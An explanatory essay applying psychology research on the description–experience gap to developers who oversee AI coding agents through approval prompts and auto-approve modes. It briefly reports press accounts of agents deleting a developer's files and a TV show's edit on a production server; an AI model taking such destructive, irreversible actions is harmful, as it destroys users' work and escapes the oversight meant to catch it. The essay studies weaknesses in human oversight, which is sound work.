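# Why hands-on users of AI agents may underweight rare catastrophic failures

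## What is the claim about people who use AI agents?

A software developer has worked with the same coding agent for several months. The agent, a program built around an AI model, edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer, and so far it has done nothing worse than write some bad code. Now it stops, as it has many times before, and shows a command that it needs permission to run. The developer can approve the command with one keystroke or first spend perhaps half a minute reading it properly.

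What the developer does next depends partly on how much weight they give to a possible disaster, and they judge that mostly from months in which none happened. Psychologists have studied choices of this kind for more than twenty years, often with students who click buttons for small sums of money. People who learn about a risk through experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, while people who read about the same risk tend to do the opposite. The hypothesis is that users of AI agents behave like the first group, so a long run of safe use leads them to give too little weight to the rare action that does serious damage.

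### Agents, approval prompts and serious failures

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. This is roughly the definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent can delete the wrong folder before anyone notices the mistake. An agent's autonomy, meaning how much it does alone, is separate from its capability, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision and ranks agents from least to most autonomous by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

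An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take one action. Products differ in when these prompts appear. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the strictest common setting prompts the user before any command outside a trusted set. A looser setting lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox (a fenced-off part of the computer) and prompts the user only when the agent needs to go beyond it. A third turns the prompts off. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode that prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

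Auto-approve is any setting that lets the agent act without asking for permission each time. One such setting in Claude Code skips nearly all checks, while another, auto mode, has a second AI model review actions in the user's place and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode from August 2026, and the company has since extended this to all plans. So the developer in the example either chose Manual mode or uses a different agent.

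The new default changes where people make decisions about the agent. Someone still chooses the mode, decides which files and servers the agent can reach, and decides how closely to read the finished work. Even in Manual mode, the prompt for a command can include an option that approves it and switches the session to auto mode, so one keystroke covers that command and most later ones.

A catastrophic failure here means a single agent action whose harm to the user or to others is hard to undo and very large compared with the benefit of one run. Writers on AI safety often use the word for far bigger harms. Anthropic graded harmful actions from 0 to 10, giving 0 to overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a company's live database, and 10 to leaking a company's entire source code. Catastrophic failures fall roughly in the upper part of that scale, but no fixed score can define them,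 because an action that only inconveniences one user may ruin another.

Two press reports describe losses of this kind. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered an allegation that Claude Code had wiped a developer's files, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covered an agent with access to a production server. Either loss would meet the definition of a catastrophic failure if there was no recent backup, whereas recovering from one would have taken about an afternoon. Most agent errors are far less serious, partly because few agent actions are irreversible. Anthropic classified a large sample of actions and found that 0.8% were.

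### Learning a risk by reading and by living with it

The claim builds on a distinction from *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004). People make a decision from description after learning the possible outcomes and their probabilities from a summary, such as a weather forecast or the leaflet in a box of pills. In a decision from experience, they have no stated probabilities and rely on outcomes they have encountered. The paper's examples include crossing a busy street and deciding whether to back up a hard drive. The description–experience gap is the difference between the choices people make in these two ways when the underlying odds are the same.

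In these experiments, people might choose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse, since it loses 3.2 points on average. Reading every approval prompt is like the certain loss, because it takes a little effort each time. Approving without reading is like the gamble, because it nearly always does no harm. In the description version, people see the odds written out. In the experience version, they see two unmarked buttons and have to click them to find out what they do.

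There are three ways to arrange the clicking, which Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, set side by side.

In free sampling, people click either button as often as they like and see an outcome each time. They then make a final choice, the only one that counts. The nearest equivalent for a developer is trying an agent on a throwaway copy of a project before using it on the real one.

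In repeated choice with feedback on the chosen option, every click counts towards the person's earnings, and the screen shows only what the chosen button paid. A person who stops using a button therefore stops learning about it.

In repeated choice with feedback on both options, people also see after each click what they would have got from the other button.

Using an agent for months is closest to repeated choice with feedback on the chosen option. The outcomes are real from the first day, and a developer who hands a task to the agent never sees how it would have gone by hand. Deciding whether to read a single approval prompt is closer to a choice with feedback on both options, since a developer who approves a command unread and sees no harm can infer that reading it would have wasted half a minute. But that inference is sound only if harm would appear promptly. A leaked password may cause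 trouble months later, or trouble that nobody traces back to the agent, and then the developer gets poorer feedback than participants in any of the laboratory experiments.

The match matters because results from one arrangement may not carry over to another. For that reason, *Description- versus experience-based choice* compared all three arrangements with described gambles.

### Choosing as if, and believing

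The claim is that hands-on users of AI agents may underweight rare catastrophic failures, which means choosing as if these failures were less likely than they are, whatever probability the users would state. Underweighting is easily confused with underestimation, which means stating a probability that is too low.

Researchers infer a weight from choices. Suppose someone picks the gamble above over the certain loss of 3, and suppose losing 32 points hurts 32 times as much as losing one. The choice makes sense only if the weight on the big loss is below 3/32, or about 0.094, which is less than its true probability of 0.10. One such choice proves little, because the person might enjoy gambling, so experimenters vary the problem.

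Two further problems each have a certain gain of 3 points as the safe option. In the first, the gamble is an 80% chance of winning 4 points, so the rare event is getting nothing. In the second, it is a 10% chance of winning 32 points, so the rare event is winning. Someone who underweights rare events should gamble in the first problem and take the safe option in the second, whereas someone who generally likes risk would tend to gamble in both.

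*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) explains that underweighting is measured against an event's true probability, which may differ from what a person has seen. A developer who has seen no serious failure in a thousand runs, and who acts as if there were none to encounter, is underweighting the risk even if that is a fair reading of those runs. Underweighting is a mismatch between behavior and the world, whatever its cause, and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone reasoned badly.

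Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, tested whether the same person can underweight a rare event when choosing and still overestimate its probability. Students chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, so both options lost 3 points on average. From the 51st round on, they also estimated after each choice how likely the loss of 20 was on the next round. A student who kept choosing the gamble while estimating the chance of the big loss at, say, 25% would be doing both. Barron and Yechiam argue that people do both, but Szollosi, Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, argue that people's beliefs are consistent with their choices.

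Finding out whether users underweight rare agent failures requires evidence of what they do, because asking them how dangerous they think their agent is can't settle the question. A developer might sincerely estimate the chance of losing something important at one in a thousand runs, which may well be too high, and then approve the next command without looking at it.

### The five premises

The claim needs all of the following to be true:

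1. Users learn an agent's risks mainly from their own runs.
2. Serious failures are so rare that most users meet none.
3. People who choose from experience underweight rare events.
4. The low weight shows itself as less checking and wider permissions.
5. The resulting level of checking is too low for the stakes.

Only the third of these five claims comes directly from laboratory experiments. The others apply it to a setting the experimenters did not have in mind, and any one of the five could be false while the others are true.

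Developers hear about agent failures from the news and from colleagues, and many people who have never used a coding agent will have heard about the lost TV season. Hertwig and Wulff sort people by whether they have a description of a risk, experience of it, both or neither, and working developers have some of both. The descriptions are often thin. Anthropic's documentation, for example, correctly warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" but gives no probability. Still, if vivid stories influence users more than their own uneventful months, the laboratory pattern for described risks might apply, and users would be too cautious.

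The claim concerns failures so rare that a regular user can go a long time without seeing one. Hertwig and Wulff give a medical example. At the low end of published estimates, two in every 10,000 children who receive the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine have a seizure brought on by fever, so a physician would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing one. If an agent did serious damage at the same rate per run (the agent's rate is invented for illustration), a developer who started ten runs every working day would need about sixteen months to have an even chance of seeing it happen. The claim would not fit an agent that failed badly every few weeks, because nearly all of its regular users would have seen it fail. Frequent small failures also complicate the claim, since they may keep people alert to the large ones.

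It is an open question whether the tendency found in the laboratory is stronger, weaker or different in kind among people who use AI agents. Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a cutoff they called somewhat arbitrary, and a 32-point swing in their experiment was worth 64 cents. Serious agent failures are presumably far rarer and do vastly more damage. The odds in an experiment also stay fixed, whereas an agent's odds of failure can change with every new model and every unfamiliar task.

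Users who give catastrophic failures too little weight might not check less. They could stop reading prompts and start watching the agent work, ready to interrupt it, which Anthropic regards as a legitimate form of oversight. Less checking is also weak evidence that users underweight these failures, because they may be tired, in a hurry, or so used to the prompts that they no longer notice them. Falling attention would look much the same from outside whatever the cause, and only some of the possible causes involve how people weigh rare events.

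Whether checking is too low depends on what it costs and what it catches. Reading a prompt is worth the trouble when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the command is dangerous, *d* the chance that a reader would notice, *L* the loss if the command runs, and *c* the cost of reading. With made-up but not silly figures, say 50 cents of the developer's time, a loss of $20,000 and a reader who notices half of all dangerous commands, reading pays whenever more than one command in 20,000 is dangerous. If a backup cuts the loss to $200, the threshold rises to one in 200. A reader who would notice only one dangerous command in ten has less reason to read in the first place. And when the loss falls on customers or colleagues, a developer can strike a sensible private balance that is far too low for everyone else. Anthropic, in the same announcement that made auto mode the default,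 still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

For these reasons, a drop in checking is weak evidence on its own that users underweight rare failures. A new user who has just read the warnings may check too much at first, and months of safe use could then reduce the checking to about the right level or to well below it.

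## How much do people underweight rare events they learn about from experience?

The third of the five premises is that people who choose from experience underweight rare events. This finding surprised researchers because the leading theory of risky choice predicted that people would overweight them.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out that theory, prospect theory, in 1979. In one of their problems, people read about two options, a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both lose 5 on average, and 83% of people chose the certain loss. When the same amounts were winnings, 72% chose the 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 over a certain 5. Overweighting the rare outcome explains both results, while a general dislike of risk would explain only the first. People who treat a 1-in-1,000 chance as if it were larger will pay both to avoid the rare loss and to have a chance at the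 rare prize. Developers who overweighted rare agent failures in this way would check too much.

### The founding experiments

In *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between options without telling them the probabilities, and showed them the result of each choice. In one problem, the first button always paid 3, while the second paid 4 on 80% of clicks and nothing on the rest. Participants chose the second button 63% of the time, according to Hertwig and colleagues, whereas only 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the equivalent gamble after reading a description of it. The rare event was getting nothing, and it seemed to put people off much less when they had learned about it by clicking.

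Barron and Erev's participants chose many times and the readers only once, so the two groups differed in more than how they had learned the odds. Hertwig and colleagues therefore used free sampling, where only one choice counts. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, gave half written descriptions, and let the other half sample the options by pressing buttons. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem. The table gives the share who chose the first option in each pair.

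| First option | Second option | Rare event | Chose the first option after reading | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | 3 for certain | winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | certain loss of 3 | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | certain loss of 3 | losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
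| 10% chance of winning 32 | 3 for certain | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The third row is the gamble that resembles approving a command without reading it. Nine of the 25 readers took it, compared with 18 of the 25 samplers. In the fourth row the samplers were more cautious than the readers, so a general taste for risk can't explain the difference. Underweighting explains the reversal, because the rare event is a disaster in the third row and a lucky escape in the fourth.

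Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The difference was always in the direction that underweighting predicts, although the one in the second row could be due to chance. The samplers' choices closely matched those of Barron and Erev's repeated choosers, so repetition alone doesn't explain the pattern.

### The size of the gap

Those 36 points are a poor guide to the effect's usual size, because each problem had 25 participants and the experimenters had picked problems that should reveal the effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled the raw data from 80 sets of choices made after sampling and 48 sets of described choices, with more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in total. Participants decided when to stop clicking in 59 of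 the 80 sampling sets, and the experimenters fixed the number of clicks in the other 21.

Wulff and colleagues measured the gap between experience and description in the free-sampling studies in two ways. On the first measure, people chose as if they underweighted the rare event 9.7 percentage points more often after sampling than after reading a description. On the second, they followed the predictions of prospect theory, which assumes that people overweight rare events, 13.4 percentage points less often after sampling. Individual studies varied a good deal, and only 21 of 33 data sets showed a gap in the expected direction on the first measure.

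Much of that variation came from the type of problem. The gap was about 20 points on either measure when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, but only 2.1 points on the first measure and 7.5 on the second when both options were risky. Wulff and colleagues suggest that if both options contain rare events, people may underweight both, and the effects may cancel out. Many of the problems with two risky options were also poor tests, because the two measures pointed to the same option, so no gap could appear.

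The choice of whether to read an approval prompt doesn't clearly belong to either type. Strictly speaking, both options are risky, because a reader who misses half of all dangerous commands still runs half the risk. Reading resembles a safe option in that it takes a predictable half minute, and the 20-point figure fits best when reading would catch nearly every dangerous command.

Months of agent use are also closer to repeated choice with feedback on the chosen option than to free sampling. Wulff and colleagues found only eight usable articles on that kind of repeated choice, and the gap in them was larger, at 21.4 points on the first measure. Most of the difference is probably due to the kinds of problem those articles used. In choices between a safe and a risky option where the rare event had a probability below about 15%, the gap was 27.6 points with repeated choice and 23.5 points with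 free sampling.

A gap of 20 points means that about one person in five would choose differently after experience than after description. It doesn't show how much each person discounts the rare event. Many people also go against the trend. Even in the founding experiment, seven of the 25 samplers turned down the gamble that risked a loss of 32.

### Have people simply not seen the rare event?

Participants stop early when they can click as long as they like. In problems with a safe option, the median in the pooled data was 14 clicks across both buttons. Samples this small often misrepresent how common a rare event is, and they show it too rarely more often than too frequently. Suppose 1,000 people each click 20 times on a button that has a 10% chance of producing a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues calculated that 285 of them would see it exactly twice, which is the true rate, 323 would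 see it more often, and 392 would see it once or never. Researchers call this gap between the observed and true rates "sampling error."

Sampling error clearly affected choices on the gamble with the 32-point loss. Twelve of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than its true rate, and all twelve took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at its true rate or more often, six (46%) took the gamble, not far above the 36% of readers who did. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the samplers may have weighed rare events much as anyone would and just hadn't seen enough of them.

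Several teams have tested this by matching the frequencies some people see to the probabilities others read. Some teams had participants click 100 times. Others dealt out a whole deck without replacement, so that the frequencies matched the probabilities exactly, or gave the frequencies one person had seen to another person as written probabilities. In the results Wulff and colleagues collected, the gap ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8. That average is larger than the 9.7 points for all problems, but it is probably fairer to compare it with the figure of about 20 for problems with a safe option, since these studies mostly used such problems.

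Some of these methods had side effects. Forcing people to click 100 times, for example, takes away their decision about when to stop, which may affect how they choose. Wulff and colleagues therefore also searched their own data for choices by people who had happened to see roughly the right frequencies, and found 3,681. A gap remained, including in five of the six problems that had enough data to examine separately. They still regard sampling error as the largest cause of the gap, but it can't be the only one. Another possible cause is that people rely on a few remembered outcomes even after seeing many.

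Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, came closer to the deflating explanation. They had 198 participants in Nottingham value gambles represented by decks of coloured cards, with each colour standing for a prize. One group read the percentages. A second group saw all 40 cards one at a time, knew that these were the whole deck, and had a record of them on the screen while deciding. Of the other three groups, one had no record, another had the record but didn't know that it covered the whole deck, and the third saw only 18 cards, which could never match the deck's true proportions.

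Overall, the gap was 9.35 points, very close to the average in the pooled data. When Cubitt and colleagues examined the possible causes one at a time, only seeing the rare card less often than its true share had a statistically significant effect. They also estimated that people, like those who read the probabilities, gave rare events more weight than the true probabilities warranted in every condition where they had seen the whole deck.

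The other possible causes may still matter. All of them shifted choices in the expected direction, and with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People who saw the whole deck but had no record of it also gave rare prizes noticeably less weight than readers did. Nobody in this experiment could lose money on a gamble, since the worst result was winning nothing or the smaller of two prizes.

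Estimates of these weights also disagree across studies. A review by Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses in which people underweighted the frequencies they had seen and 14 in which they overweighted them. So there is good evidence that experience leads people to underweight rare events relative to the true odds, but poor evidence that it leads them to underweight the frequencies they have actually seen.

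Both accounts predict that a developer who has never seen an agent do serious damage will give too little weight to that possibility. They differ on developers who have seen it happen. If sampling error is the whole explanation, developers who have met failures at their true rate should be about as cautious as someone who has read the statistics, and perhaps too cautious. If something else also contributes, these developers should still underweight failures to some extent.

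### Less certain knowledge

People learn less from even an accurate sample than from a stated probability. Suppose someone clicks ten times on the button with the 32-point loss and sees the loss once. The observed rate matches the true rate of 10%, but as far as the sampler knows, the true rate could well be 5%, which would make the gamble better than the certain loss of 3. Someone who has read that the rate is 10% knows that the gamble is worse on average, while the sampler can only think that likely.

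Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, put numbers on this difference. They start by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then update on the sample, which gives what they call statistical confidence. In the present example, the gamble is the better option if the loss has a probability below 3/32. After one loss in ten clicks, the probability that the rate is below that threshold is

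1 − (1 − 3/32)¹¹ − 11 × (3/32) × (1 − 3/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.

For the reader it is zero. So if samplers take the gamble more often than readers, part of the reason may be that they have weaker grounds for rejecting it.

To find out how much of the gap this explains, Klingebiel and Zhu added a third group to the usual two. The first group clicked and saw outcomes, and the second read the same frequencies as exact probabilities. The new group read a record of someone else's clicks, so they had to draw conclusions from a sample they hadn't gathered themselves. In two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, the new group's results fell between those of the other two. About a third of the gap came from having a sample instead of exact odds, and the rest from gathering the sample oneself. The second part is tentative because the difference between the group that clicked and the group that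 read someone else's record fell just short of statistical significance.

The argument covers only some users of AI agents. In their main analysis, Klingebiel and Zhu excluded anyone who had clicked fewer than five times or had not yet seen both outcomes, and most users have not yet seen a catastrophic failure. The result is more relevant to a team that reads a log of several hundred harmless runs by colleagues. The log is a described sample, and it may produce some of the same underweighting as the team's own runs.

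The comparison with AI agents may also be weak because developers know that an agent can delete files, while participants in many button experiments don't know which outcomes are possible. A participant who never sees the loss of 32 has no idea that it exists. Klingebiel and Zhu cite earlier studies that told participants the possible outcomes in advance and found little underweighting, or even overweighting. But their own participants also knew the possible outcomes, and the gap was about as large as in earlier work.

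### Judging each round separately

In Barron and Yechiam's study, students kept choosing a gamble that could lose them 20 points, even though they overestimated the probability of that loss. Szollosi and colleagues repeated the task in three experiments with 412 people in all, using 120 rounds and feedback on both options. They found the same combination of risky choices and overestimates, then looked at how each person's answers changed from round to round.

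The loss came at random, with the same 15% chance every time, but most participants seemed to think they could predict it. Just after a loss they rated another one unlikely, and as harmless rounds went by they rated it more likely. Only 23% gave estimates that showed no such pattern. 83% of participants gambled less often when they had just rated a loss more likely.

A made-up case shows how this can lead a participant to overestimate the chance of a loss on average and still gamble in most rounds. The gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of losing 20 is below 15%. Suppose a participant puts that chance at 5% in seven rounds out of ten and at 60% in the other three, when a loss seems due. The average estimate is about 22%, which is too high, but the participant still gambles in seven rounds out of ten, and each choice is consistent with the estimate for that round. The actual participants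 also remembered the past fairly well, recalling about 15 losses on average when they had seen 18.

Szollosi and colleagues dispute that people's choices contradict their beliefs, but their participants still took the gamble most of the time. They found that paying participants extra for accurate estimates brought the estimates closer to 15% and, if anything, made them gamble more.

With AI agents, judging each case separately is often sensible. The buttons in the experiment gave no clue about the next outcome, but an approval prompt shows the command, and a command that lists files is safer than one that deletes them. A developer might believe that agents are dangerous in general and still judge nearly every command they see to be harmless. That would be a mistake only if they overrate their ability to tell harmless commands from dangerous ones, and the experiment suggests that people readily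 see patterns where there are none.

### When people have read the odds as well

Sampling error and uncertain knowledge can explain a gap only if people don't know the odds. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert, Plonsky and colleagues (2017) showed participants a full description of both options throughout, except in problems that deliberately left out some probabilities. Participants chose 25 times. After each choice from the sixth on, they also saw what both options had paid.

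One of the fully described problems offered a choice between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Participants moved towards the gamble once the feedback began. Both options lose 1 on average, so a preference for either could be a matter of taste. The shift is evidence of underweighting because participants already knew the odds, and a series of mostly harmless outcomes still made the gamble more attractive. On its own, this shift could also mean that people grow more tolerant of risk as they go on, but that explanation fits badly with the founding experiments, where experience made people less willing to gamble on a rare prize.

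This is probably the most relevant laboratory result for developers who have read the warnings about AI agents. Erev and colleagues' participants knew the exact probability and size of the loss, which is far more than anyone could learn from such warnings, and feedback still changed their choices. The experiment doesn't show how much feedback would change people's choices when the loss is serious.

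More recent work looks at choices in which people know one option by description and the other by experience. A developer faces such a choice when comparing a familiar agent with a new one known only from its documentation. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) compared these mixed choices with choices between two described options and between two sampled ones. In the first of its two experiments, 219 people each made 112 choices.

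People weighed outcomes and probabilities differently when both options were described than when both were sampled, as earlier studies had found. The difference disappeared when one option was described and the other sampled. People seemed to evaluate the two options in the same way, and they showed no general preference for either kind. If that holds outside the laboratory, developers don't judge an agent more leniently just because they have used it. But Tiede and colleagues analyzed how people weighed the outcomes they had seen. A developer who has never seen a familiar agent fail would still leave its failures out when comparing it with a rival whose documentation may mention failures.

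### From laboratory gambles to catastrophes

In most of these experiments, a rare event has a probability between 5% and 20%, and the rarest one in the founding study came up once in 40 clicks. The invented rate used earlier for an agent, two serious failures in 10,000 runs, makes a failure 250 times rarer than a 1-in-20 loss. In choices with a safe option, the gap grows as the event becomes rarer, which suggests that it wouldn't vanish at the agent's failure rate, but nobody has measured it there. At that rate, about 98 out of 100 people who clicked 100 times would see no failure, so their choices would depend almost entirely on what they had heard or imagined. Button experiments are much less informative about choices made on that basis.

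Raising the stakes doesn't seem to eliminate the gap, at least within the range that researchers can afford. The gap in the pooled data was about the same whether or not participants were paid according to their choices. Wulff and colleagues also list an experiment with stakes ten times the usual size. The higher stakes evidently made people look harder, since they clicked about three times as often before choosing, but there was still a gap of 13 points. Ten times a few cents is still very little money, though, and a developer who could lose a company's database might take a different kind of care.

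The options in the laboratory gambles are also close in value. Losing 3 points for certain is on average only 0.2 points better than a 10% chance of losing 32, a difference of less than half a cent at the rate Hertwig and colleagues paid. Someone who gives the loss a weight of 0.09 instead of 0.10 will choose the gamble, so a slight bias can change many choices. In decisions about agents, one option may be much better than the other. With the earlier figures for a developer's time and losses, reading a prompt is worth the time whenever more than one command in 20,000 is dangerous. If the true rate were one in 2,000, a developer would have to give the danger less than a tenth of its proper weight before skipping the prompt seemed worthwhile. A 20-point gap on gambles this close can't show whether people discount rare events that heavily.

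Laboratory participants can also keep playing after a loss. In the first two experiments by Szollosi and colleagues, participants started with 1,000 points and played 120 rounds. Someone who always took the certain loss would lose 360 points, as would someone who always gambled, because the loss of 20 came up exactly 18 times. A participant who underweighted the rare loss therefore finished no worse off than anyone else, and had another round in which to respond after each loss. A developer who loses the only copy of a project can't average the damage over many rounds, and may not get another chance.

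## Why does more experience not correct the error?

If people underweight rare losses mainly because they have seen too few of them, using an agent for longer should help. A student who clicks 15 times can easily miss a loss that has a 10% chance, but a developer with thousands of runs has had many more opportunities to see failures.

Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, gave three groups of students in Basel increasing amounts of experience with the six problems from the founding experiment. The first group played for small stakes and clicked a median of 11 times, and half of their samples never included the rare outcome. In the second group, the high-stakes players already mentioned, the median was 33 clicks and that share fell to 25%. The third group had to click 100 times, and only 10% of their samples lacked the rare outcome. On average,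 the groups' choices differed from those of people who had read the odds by 27 percentage points in the first group, 13 in the second and 17 in the third. More experience shrank the gap at first, but tripling it again did not shrink the gap further. When asked how often each outcome had come up, the second and third groups slightly overestimated the rare ones, so they hadn't forgotten them.

One explanation is reliance on small samples, which means that people decide from a few remembered outcomes even when they have observed many.

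### A handful of remembered runs

Suppose an agent does serious damage with probability *p* on each run, and a developer deciding whether to check its next action thinks back to *k* past runs, picked at random. Each of those runs was harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them were harmless is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. That chance is above one half whenever

*k* < ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*).

If a failure has a 5% chance of happening on each run, someone who recalls 13 runs or fewer will usually recall no failure. The psychologist Ido Erev calculates the exact limit as 13.51 in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. For a failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the limit is 692 runs, which is more than anyone would think back over before pressing a key.

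Relying on a few remembered runs can lead a developer to choose the worse option. Suppose skipping a check gains 1 point in 95% of runs, because it saves time, and loses 30 points in the other 5%, while checking always gives 0. Skipping is worse, because its average value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55. Now suppose the developer recalls five runs in which they skipped the check and chooses whichever option would have scored higher in those five. They will skip the check 77% of the time, because that is the chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five went wrong and skipping looks like a steady gain of 1. If any did go wrong, skipping averages −5.2 points or lower, and the developer checks.

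| Runs the developer averages | How often skipping looks better |
|---|---|
| 5 recalled at random | 77% |
| 13 recalled at random | 51% |
| 20 recalled at random | 36% |
| Every run in a record of 100 | 26% |
| Every run in a record of 1,000 | under 1% |

The last two rows show how experience could help someone who used all of it, but the developer in the example recalls only a new handful of runs for each decision. About 5% of their memories are losses after 100 runs and after 1,000, so five memories picked from either collection will usually include none. With ten times as much experience, the developer still skips about 77% of the time.

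In roughly one decision out of four, a loss comes to mind and this developer checks, so an observer would see someone who is occasionally careful for no obvious reason.

The number of past runs that users recall matters only if they have experienced a failure. Users who have never had one will recall only harmless runs, however many they recall, so what they can infer from their whole record matters more.

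*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment long enough to show whether people learn to avoid gambles with a rare, large loss. Students made 288 choices and saw the outcomes of both options after each one. One group's problems included a choice between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40. In the second half of the session, that group still took the gamble 79% of the time. Someone who decided by recalling three past outcomes at random would take it about 73% of the time, because that is the chance that none of the three was a loss (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

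In that problem the rare outcome was also the largest loss in the experiment, as a catastrophic failure would be for a developer. People tend to remember extreme outcomes well, which partly offset the underweighting. A second group was offered a gamble whose rare bad outcome was zero, which was not extreme. They took it 91% of the time, 12 points more often than the first group risked losing 40. Mason and colleagues reproduced this pattern by assuming that people recall three outcomes and are slightly more likely to recall extreme ones.

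There may be a good reason for that bias in memory. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that people with little time to decide should think disproportionately about the most important consequences, even at the expense of likelier ones. A developer who has once lost a database will probably recall it more often than its frequency alone would suggest. But a real catastrophe may stand out far more than the most extreme outcome in the experiment, which was only the biggest number on the screen.

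### Why use so few memories?

The error persists partly because gathering more experience takes time. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, considered why people in free-sampling experiments stop after about seven clicks on each button. Each further click takes a few seconds and may be worth less than a cent. Short-term memory may also limit sampling, since an earlier study found that people's working-memory capacity was related to how many outcomes they sampled.

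One suggested explanation is that small samples make choices easier by exaggerating the difference between options. Suppose someone clicks seven times on a button with a 10% chance of winning 32 points and wins nothing, which happens almost half the time. The button then looks 3 points worse than a guaranteed 3 points, though it is 0.2 points better on average. In 81% of the choices in the founding experiment, the samples made the two options look further apart than they were. In the skipped-check example, five harmless runs make skipping look 1 point better, while one loss in five runs makes it look 5.2 points worse. Both differences are larger than the true difference of 0.55 points.

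These explanations concern people who can stop clicking when they like. A developer's months of past use are fixed, but the developer still decides how long to think about an approval prompt. Recalling a few hundred past runs would take longer than reading the command, which would defeat the purpose of not reading it.

Poor memory for frequencies is a less likely explanation, because people estimate fairly well how often they have seen something, as the Basel students did. But Hertwig (2011) points out in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* that people may not use this knowledge when choosing.

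A direct question may prompt people to use what they know. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, argue that people give a rare event more weight when it is merely mentioned. They cite a study in which people estimated how likely it was that a car wouldn't start because of a fault in its fuel system. The average estimate rose from 15% to 23% when people saw a list of possible fuel-system faults. This may be why a developer can give a high estimate when asked about lost files and still approve the next routine prompt, which doesn't remind them of that risk.

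### The delayed reaction to a loss

People might rely on their latest memories, which are the easiest to retrieve. If so, they would be most cautious right after a rare loss and relax as harmless outcomes accumulate.

The data show a different pattern, which Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, call the wavy recency effect. Erev and Marx illustrate it with experiments in which people chose 100 times between a certain zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, and saw what both had paid. People's tendency to avoid the gamble because of a rare loss was weakest about 3 trials after the loss and strongest 11 to 16 trials after.

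Plonsky and colleagues explain the wave by assuming that people look for past situations similar to the present one and choose whatever worked best in them. People judge similarity partly by recent outcomes. Erev gives the example of a gamble that has a 10% chance of losing 10 points and otherwise gains 1, which makes it slightly worse on average than a certain zero. A player in round 64 looks for earlier rounds that followed the same three outcomes as the current one.

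If the last three rounds were all harmless, the player can expect to find about 44 matching rounds. These usually include some losses, and the chance that the gamble looks worthwhile is about 50%. If one of the last three rounds brought a loss, the situation is unusual, so the player has fewer than five matching rounds. A set that small often contains no loss, and the chance that the gamble looks worthwhile rises to about 60%.

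A developer who judges risk by similar past cases may have few to draw on, even after a thousand runs. When the agent proposes a command that alters a live database, the developer will learn little from the hundreds of times it edited a text file. They may think instead of the four times it altered a database, all of which went well. Those four cases are the most relevant, but they are far too few to reliably reveal a failure that happens even 1 time in 20.

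Experience could correct more of the error under the similarity account than under random recall. If people always matched on the last three outcomes, the bias should shrink slowly, because the number of matching rounds would grow with practice. After 640 rounds, the player in Erev's case would have about 50 precedents for a recent loss, up from five. The bias would persist if people drew finer distinctions as they learned more, and Erev and Marx think the number of categories people use may be extremely large. They argue that when nobody can tell which past cases are relevant, the search for similar ones produces choices that look like random recall of a small sample.

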